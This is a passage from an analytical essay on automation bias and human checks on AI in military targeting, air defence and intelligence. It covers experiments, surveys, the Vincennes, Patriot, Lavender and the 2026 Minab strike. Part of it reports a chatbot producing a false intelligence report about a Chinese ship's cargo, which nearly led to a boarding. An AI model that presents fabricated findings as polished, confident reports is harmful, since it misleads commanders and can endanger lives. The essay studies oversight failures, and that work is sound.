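| **Explanation helps the officer recognise lawful targets** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Explanation only makes the software more persuasive** | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Both explanations close the gap completely, but the second one only leads to ten more unlawful strikes. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how often people approve them.

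### Shooting decisions with AI labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy decided whether to shoot in simulated combat. Each played a gunner operating a weapon remotely to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached the gunner's colleagues or walked past them. The trainees could fire by clicking a mouse, but were ordered to do so only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

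The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera. Some clips had on-screen labels like those from object-recognition software, and these could be right or wrong. The first 54 trainees saw clear video, and the labels had no detectable effect on whether they made the right decision. The researchers thought the trainees might not have needed labels to see what was happening, so they showed darker, blurred clips to another 27. The labels again had no statistically significant effect.

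In one series, the stranger held either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the video was clear and the stranger wore military clothing, trainees made the right decision 94 percent of the time for the rifle but only 32 percent for the camera. That means they shot the person with the camera about two-thirds of the time. Right labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but their model showed no difference between right and wrong labels when the video was clear.

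Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless describe the trainees as hesitant to pull the trigger. They report that with clear video, trainees were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have shot. These figures don't fit the estimates for the camera and the rifle. They would fit if they meant that 96.1 percent of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right, but only 68.9 percent of their decisions to shoot were. In that case, the trainees were too quick to shoot.

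When a label appeared, it was wrong about half the time. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake, which was sensible given how unreliable the labels were. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence that soldiers ignore AI even when they need it. The researchers suggest making the labels right 80 percent of the time in future experiments.

The second round was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For a person with a rifle in blurred video, the model's estimated chance of a right decision is 90 percent with a right label, 87 percent with a wrong one and 70 percent with none. With only 27 trainees, differences of this size could be real or due to chance. The trainees thought the labels mattered more in blurred video, where they said wrong labels had made their decisions worse in 45 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent in clear video.

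In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also prefer to trust their own eyes. The second explanation would apply much less to a battle manager, who can't check a fuel forecast by sight.

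### What officers say they would trust

Researchers have mostly surveyed more senior officers about AI, rather than having them use it in experiments. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random. For example, one system might be for lethal use with little human control and another for non-lethal use with more. Comparing many judgements shows how much each feature affects them.

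The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions if its purpose was non-lethal, it was more precise and people kept some control. International oversight also increased their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. An earlier survey of US cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had similar results. Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how the military should use and oversee it.

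Lushenko argues that the officers' answers contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The answers do show that officers have thought about when AI deserves trust, but stated trust predicts behaviour poorly. The nurses, for example, accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite trusting them less. Such a survey is more useful for learning which systems officers would be willing to adopt than for predicting how they would use them.

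### Fatigue, volume, orders and long experience

The West Point survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Participants in Mackworth's clock experiment missed many more signals in their second half hour than in their first, so the West Point and Australian experiments would have ended before much of that decline appeared. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say their short clips left no time for trainees to become tired, whereas real operations can last for hours.

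The experiments also involved unrealistically few decisions. An exception is Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain's Navy experiment, in which people redirected up to 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles. But it tested only the effect of a heavy workload. It didn't give operators wrong advice, so it couldn't measure how often they accept such advice when busy.

Officers can also approve more strikes overall while being more cautious about each one, if AI recommends enough targets. Shereshevsky imagines people identifying 100 lawful targets in a year while an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 90 percent of the targets people identified and only 60 percent of the AI's, the number of approved strikes would still rise from 90 to almost 11,000. Shereshevsky worries that AI could therefore cause far more destruction even if every strike were lawful. This argument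 is theoretical, and officers might not have enough aircraft or missiles to carry out so many strikes.

Participants also had no commander to answer to. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The staff would then make the same mistakes as people with automation bias, even if none of them was biased. Testing people one at a time would not reveal this, so the researchers suggest studying teams.

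Responsibility could also push people towards the machine's answer. Dobos and colleagues, citing Cummings, describe "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly because they can share the blame with it if something goes wrong. An officer who rejects the software's advice and turns out to be wrong may have to explain that decision alone, a pressure that survey participants don't face.

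The experiments' largest omission is probably long experience with a machine that is nearly always right. Each cadet received the AI's advice only four or five times, and about half of it was wrong. Researchers make the advice wrong that often because they need to see how people respond to errors. If it were right 97 percent of the time, as the best DASH 3 software's plans were, about three-quarters of people who saw ten pieces of advice would never see a wrong one. But a battle manager who reads 100 such plans a night would see about 9,000 in three months, about 8,730 of them good. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

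## Air defence and targeting errors in operations

Military crews work for months or years with machines that are nearly always right, and they answer to commanders and have lives at stake. But real accidents have no comparison group, and armed forces usually investigate their own. Experts still disagree about whether people in some of the best-known cases trusted a machine too much or too little.

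### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship.

According to Kahn and colleagues in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew could have checked whether it was climbing, but the display showed altitude only as a number, so they had to compare readings over time. They also radioed the aircraft several times and got no answer.

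According to the Navy's inquiry, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the same time. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier.

Crootof cites the shootdown as a case of automation bias. In this account, Aegis wrongly marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter, and the crew deferred to the symbol despite evidence against it, such as the aircraft's size. Kahn and colleagues cite it for nearly the opposite reason. They say that the Navy trained its crews to put their own judgement ahead of the system's, and that the crew then misread a system that was working correctly.

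These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the fighter label came from a person. A sailor picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, and reported an F-14. Once the label was on the shared display, the rest of the crew couldn't easily tell that it was a colleague's guess and not a measurement. They trusted the aircraft type on the display but overlooked the altitude it showed.

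The Navy's investigators emphasised stress and people's tendency to fit information to the attack they expect. David Carlson, who commanded a US frigate nearby, blamed the captain's aggressiveness instead. Iran has never accepted that the shootdown was an innocent mistake.

A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the electronic equipment for identifying aircraft could fail. It also told crews that if time was short and an aircraft didn't give the correct signal, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Crews following this rule would treat an airliner with a broken transmitter as an enemy. Whether the rule is sensible depends on how many aircraft that fail to give the correct signal are attackers, and in most places very few are.

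### Patriot batteries, 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system has settings much like those of Aegis. In one, the system identifies a threat and waits for a person to fire, while in another it fires unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues report that the Navy has several sailors identify each radar track, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic firing the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

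During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and fired at it.

In the Tornado's case, the battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radar missile that seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked a good link to other radars that might have given a fuller picture. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

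In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed a chain of failures by people and machines, and found that the system's operating rules, displays and software did not suit the mission. Kahn and colleagues add that Army training relied on rote drills. Crews had also heard about Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, and they learned to fire early and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system misidentified the target and the person who had to approve the launch approved it.

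Patriot's earlier success in the Gulf War was doubtful. In 1992 the US General Accounting Office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of the system's engagements in that war. The crews of 2003 may therefore have trusted Patriot partly because of an overstated record.

The Board also pointed out that real threats were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main part of the war, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The Army had instead trained its crews for heavy missile attacks with few friendly aircraft about, where nearly all the alarms would be real and a crew would be right to fire without hesitating.

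The Army then asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, to study what had gone wrong. Hawley, who had worked on Patriot's automation decades earlier, concluded that the Army had turned operators into monitors without asking whether people can do that job well. He also concluded that crews needed longer and harder training to recognise when the system was wrong. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues wrote that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

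Training alone might not have saved the Tornado. The battery crew had a minute to decide, the aircraft didn't answer their identification signal, and they had no second radar picture. A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but they would have been risking their own lives on little more than general doubt. Better links between batteries would have given them another radar picture to check against their own.

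### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine anonymously that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

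The officers said Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, based on a check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking that a target was male could have removed only the women who were wrongly listed.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the military's approval records, which it hasn't published.

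If the officers' account is right, commanders knew about Lavender's error rate and authorised wide use of its list anyway. An officer who approved a name in 20 seconds was therefore relying on Lavender about as much as the commanders intended. Automation bias is a poor description of this, and a course on it would probably have changed little.

Later reporting focused more on how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, far more than was usual in earlier conflicts with Hamas. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces followed the law.

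Limits on bystander deaths can matter much more than the software's accuracy. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes on one suspected militant each. The software misidentifies 10 of the suspects, and each strike also kills three bystanders on average, well under the limit of 20. The strikes kill 10 misidentified people and 300 bystanders. Halving the software's error rate would prevent five mistaken strikes and save 20 people, including 15 bystanders. A stricter limit that reduced bystander deaths to one per strike would save 200 people.

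### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility.

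The school in Minab had once shared a compound with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The US target database still listed the site as military.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in an intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement was years behind schedule, and government auditors had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

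The analyst had done an adviser's job, but the advice never got to where it could change a decision. People reviewed the building several more times without changing the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked what procedure analysts have for reporting a doubtful target and who must then review it. The answers matter because someone had already spotted the mistake, so the failure seems to have been one of procedure.

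Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN in March that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, produced the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets. Bloomberg's investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes, found that Maven recommended the school's site, among others, for attack on the first day. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes.

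Commanders received Maven's recommendation, but the software for developing targets also displayed warnings that some of the intelligence was years old and needed to be checked again. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

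The US military had years to check the target in the Iran school strike, while the crew of the Vincennes had only minutes to check theirs. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers would normally also check such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Comparing an old satellite image with a new one would have shown the wall and the entrance, and a simple internet search could have turned up the school. Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it's unclear whether anyone asked for it.

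#### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for reducing civilian deaths, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. According to Crootof, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to carry it out. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

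Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the year before March 2026. They were judging the whole year, and some may have had a stake in the programme. The case is fairly strong for Minab, because a specialist looking for civilians near the base would have had several easy ways to find a school. But a specialist could have helped only if commanders had waited for the answer, and they had already bypassed the warnings.

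### Whether to blame the AI or the records

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for missing subtle changes in satellite images or failing to put public information about the school into the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people.

This may be true of AI that someone has asked to look for signs of civilian use, but it wasn't true of the system the military was using, if Bloomberg is right that Maven recommended the site. Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Albergotti was writing in March, months before Bloomberg's report.

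Crootof thinks that asking whether AI is to blame distracts from a flawed process for choosing targets. Earlier American mistakes support this view. In 2015 a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 another US strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof attributes both to people who read ambiguous information as confirming what they expected. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. The Minab entry was wrong before Maven processed it, and a list drawn up by hand could have included the same building.

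The accounts are compatible, because a wrong entry and a failure to check it both contributed to the strike. It is harder to say whether the staff showed automation bias. That depends on how often Maven's recommendations were wrong and whether the same staff would have checked a human analyst's list more carefully, and nobody has published figures on either.

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* describes the warnings as automated. If they were, commanders accepted one output from their software and disregarded another. Haste explains this better than a general tendency to trust machines too much, because accepting the recommendation and ignoring the warning both let the work continue.

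The warnings may also have been so common that commanders learned little from them. According to Common Dreams, the law professor Adil Haque noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and six of those 600 were civilian sites. Then 99% of the warnings would be false alarms. Checking all 600 at half an hour each would take 300 person-hours, or 38 people working an eight-hour shift. For a war planned in advance, that is little work to avoid six strikes like the one on Minab. But a commander who had seen hundreds of false alarms might still have stopped reading the warnings.

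### What the unpublished inquiry leaves open

A general from outside Central Command investigated the strike and submitted a first version of the findings in April, but Central Command held on to the report. A US official told CNN that the delay was needed to examine failures going back years and involving several layers of possible missteps. By early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this importance. The official said the general's inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

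Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had published no findings and announced no release date. President Trump has said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders don't know whether Maven simply passed on the old database entry or combined it with other evidence. They also don't know how long the person who approved the strike spent on the target, or what that person saw on the screen, including whether it showed the age of the images or the warning. If the warning appeared only on someone else's screen, the approver may have had no particular reason to doubt the target.

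Accounts also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says that such models scan and summarise documents, while Maven suggests the targets. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that a person had made the final call. This was his opinion, though it agrees with Bloomberg's description of Maven as informing a human decision. His statement leaves out whether the person had the time and information to decide differently. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing in September, saying that human approval may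 not be enough to keep people in control.

The legal argument doesn't depend on how much AI contributed. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the US military had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly failed to do so. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. For both conclusions, the most important facts in the inquiry may be about the warnings, because a commander who had been told the information was out of date could have asked for a new check.

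### How long it takes to review 1,000 targets

Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day takes very different amounts of work depending on how closely people look at each one.

| Time spent on each target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | People needed for one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| **20 seconds** | 5.6 | 1 |
| **10 minutes** | 167 | 21 |
| **1 hour** | 1,000 | 125 |

One officer can approve all 1,000 targets in under six hours at the pace described in the Lavender report. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 30 times as much work, but 21 people could finish in one shift. That is a modest number for a military with thousands of people preparing target lists. The 166 civilian-harm staff could have done it in about an hour if all had been available and trained for it, though many presumably had other duties.

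Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 targets are civilian sites, and that a 20-second look catches one of them while a ten-minute check catches seven. The longer check takes about 161 more person-hours and prevents six more mistaken strikes, or about 27 hours for each strike prevented. These catch rates are invented, but the real ones would have to be far worse before the extra work seemed not worth doing.

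More time helps only if reviewers use it to look at new information. People had reviewed the Minab site repeatedly and kept its entry each time. A reviewer who spends ten minutes rereading an old record will probably approve it again, but with a recent satellite image and a map of local schools, the same reviewer might need only two minutes to catch an error.

A false alarm about a fixed building also does less harm than one in air defence. If a reviewer wrongly doubts the target, the military can usually strike it a day later, whereas a crew that wrongly doubts an incoming missile may not survive. Fixed sites chosen in advance therefore suit a slow check, which can start long before the war. Moving targets are harder to check because a vehicle may be gone in ten minutes.

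Reviewers' experience matters as well as their number, because twenty-one inexperienced reviewers might miss what a few experts would notice. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, the jobs were hard to fill. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

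### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting in September, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets. Before a strike, staff must follow stricter procedures for reviewing planned targets and updating information about them.

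These changes would have addressed the immediate cause of the Minab error, since public information and recent images both showed a school. But Maven still can't correct the official database itself, so if it flags a building as a school, someone with the authority to change the entry has to act on the flag. Otherwise a correct flag could end up in the wrong place, as the analyst's 2019 note did.

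Commanders could also bypass a new flag as they bypassed the old warnings. A rule that keeps a target off the strike list until someone resolves the flag would be harder to ignore, at least if a named officer had to give a written reason for overruling it. It isn't clear from the reporting whether the new procedures include such a rule. The military hasn't published how many wrong entries the changes have uncovered, so there is no way yet to tell how well they work. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that wrong or outdated intelligence could cause another deadly mistake.

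### Maven's earlier record

Maven was once clearly worse than people at recognising objects in images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because AI has improved so much since. They also have little bearing on the Minab strike, because recognising a tank is a different task from knowing who uses a building.

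An attack in Syria in 2019 shows that detecting something is different from knowing what it is. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from work. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

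Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to decide, probably quickly and in the dark, whether the people in it were a threat. Without Maven, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, so better detection may have led to the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that the attack had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

Shabibi wrote the account for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in wars, as part of a study of US strikes in Somalia published in November 2026. Maven arrived there in December 2017, earlier than the public had known. The study found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

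This is useful evidence against the claim that AI targeting automatically protects civilians. It can't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified and other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, for example, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which alone could have increased civilian harm.

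An increase in strikes can also raise total civilian deaths even when the military takes greater care over each strike, as in Shereshevsky's example of an AI system that generates 50 targets a day. If a military goes from 20 strikes a year that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each to 60 that kill 0.3 each, total deaths rise from 10 to 18. A critic of the software could then correctly cite the higher total, and a defender could correctly cite the lower average per strike.

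To separate these effects, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes from the same months that didn't. Even then, the military might have used Maven mainly for the harder cases, which would bias the comparison. The military could at least release the list of strikes, which are now several years old.

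## Intelligence reports and missile warnings

Anyone can compare two satellite images and see that a fence has gone up between a school and a naval base. A report that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon is harder to check, because the reader can't look inside the containers and secrecy rules may hide which informant or intercepted call the claim came from.

The truth may also come out too late to help, or never. The questions in IARPA's forecasting competition had clear answers by a set date, but many intelligence questions don't. A navy that boards the ship finds out what is on board, but if it lets the ship go, the analyst may never learn whether the report was right, and nobody can add the case to the analyst's record.

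Intelligence also passes through many people. A linguist translates an intercepted call, an analyst combines it with other reports, an editor shortens the result, and a briefer gives a commander two sentences. Each may see only the previous person's summary. If the linguist wrote "possibly a centrifuge" and the editor dropped "possibly", the commander has no way to notice.

### The report about a Chinese ship

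In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the report claimed that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military, which made plans to intercept the ship.

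According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a report in the standard format. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation.

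The public account comes from four anonymous people who spoke to CNN, and not all of them confirmed every detail. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

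CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times.

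*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that it isn't known how the error came to light. For anyone designing a human check, this is the most important gap. A rule may have required someone to compare the report with the manifest before a boarding, in which case the same check could work again, or one officer may have happened to be suspicious. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Without knowing how many there were and how many went uncaught, nobody can estimate how often a late review works.

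Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, especially if the manifest was available and contradicted the chatbot. It fits the commanders less well, because they may have thought they were relying on an ordinary analyst's work and not on a machine.

The familiar format seems to have misled them. Formal reports used to take hours to write, so a well-written one was some evidence that a person had spent that time thinking about its contents. A chatbot can now produce the same format in seconds. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source.

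There was probably time to check, because a cargo ship at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles a day and a navy can follow it while someone rereads the manifest. Officers who receive a missile warning have only minutes to check it.

### Petrov's missile alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that received satellite warnings. The computer indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly judged the warning false. The satellite system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but by Petrov's own account he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

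In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning that didn't depend on the computer's output. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. Staff who watched the satellite's images for the glow of a rocket saw none. Petrov also knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it.

Soviet ground radars, which were separate instruments, also detected nothing. But they couldn't detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence in the first minutes and much stronger evidence later. It is hard to know how much each fact influenced Petrov at the time, because he was recalling the night years afterwards. The airline pilots in Mosier's experiments sincerely remembered warning signs that had never appeared, and Petrov's situation was far more stressful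 than theirs.

A rough calculation shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose a surprise attack comes once in 50 years, and the system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm once every two years. There are 25 false alarms for every real attack, so a warning has about a 4 percent chance of being real. Suppose also that half of false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but just one real attack in 20 would begin that way. The chance that a five-missile warning is real falls to about 0.4 percent.

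False alarms don't always show a suspiciously small number of missiles. In November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers found the error by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations, whose readings hadn't passed through the faulty computer and showed no missiles.

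Petrov's success is weak evidence that people are reliable checkers. It is a single case, and a person who judged only half of all warnings correctly would have had an even chance of getting this one right. Since no attack came, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have done just as well that night. Petrov thought that colleagues with a purely military education would have passed the warning on, which would mean the outcome depended on who was on duty.

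The US-China statement on nuclear weapons keeps the launch decision with people, but it doesn't ensure that they have independent facts, as Petrov did. A leader's decision would still count as human if it relied on a polished report that a chatbot wrote from bad data.

### How one report becomes three

The usual protection against a bad report is confirmation from a second source, but this works only if the second source didn't get its information from the first. To know that, a reader needs the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way.

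Suppose an informant at a port reports centrifuge parts on the pier. By Thursday an analyst who searches for supporting evidence finds three documents.

| Day | Document | What it says | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | Informant's report | "Crates on the pier hold centrifuge parts" | One informant |
| **Tuesday** | Report from an allied agency | "A reliable source reports centrifuge parts" | Monday's report |
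| **Wednesday** | AI summary of the week's reporting | "Multiple reports indicate centrifuge parts" | Monday's and Tuesday's reports |

Before reading any of them, the analyst thought there was a 10 percent chance that the parts were there, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the informant is six times as likely to make this report if the parts are there as if they aren't. One report multiplies the odds by six:

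> 1/9 × 6 = 6/9, a probability of 40 percent

An analyst who treats the three documents as independent and equally good multiplies by six three times:

> 1/9 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 24, a probability of 96 percent

The correct answer is still 40 percent, because the second and third documents add no new evidence. If the informant misread a label, all three documents are wrong.

Secrecy makes it easy to count one source twice. If an ally hides its source's identity, the analyst can't see that the ally's "reliable source" is the informant behind an earlier report. A machine summary can make this worse if someone saves it in the same database as the original reports, because the next search will return it alongside them. Asking a second chatbot doesn't help if it reads the same documents.

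Long before chatbots, people mistook repeated reports from one source for independent evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly 100 reports based on what he told German intelligence officers, which may have looked like a large body of evidence even though it all came from one man. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

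Press coverage of the Chinese ship is a smaller example. Shipping publications, a Singaporean newspaper and Chinese state media covered the incident, but their facts about it came from CNN and its four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* also changed the story, saying that a Special Operations Command analyst found that AI had generated the report. In CNN's account, the analyst wrote the report. Someone who read only the Jerusalem Post's version might conclude that analysts are good at catching chatbots' mistakes.

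An agency can reduce double counting by giving each original observation a number that stays with it through every translation and summary. Software can then count each observation once, without revealing the informant's name. The method depends on allies attaching the numbers too, which they may refuse to do if they think it exposes their sources. It also won't detect that two informants heard the same rumour.

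### Experiments with analysts

Few published experiments test how intelligence analysts use AI. In one of the most realistic, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), 29 German soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence had 30 minutes to analyse a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. They worked from 50 news articles, about a third of which had nothing to do with the attack. Fourteen soldiers had software that answered questions, summarised articles and labelled names and places, while the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts did the same task without a time limit, and their answers set the standard for scoring.

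The soldiers with AI scored significantly higher, mainly because they did better on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the gas had injured. Scores on questions that needed an argument did not differ significantly. The soldiers with AI also came closer to the experts when judging how likely various claims were, but they were no more confident in the available information.

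The experts took nearly four hours on average, while the soldiers had only 30 minutes, with or without AI. The difference therefore doesn't support the suggestion Nitzl and colleagues draw from it, that AI may save time.

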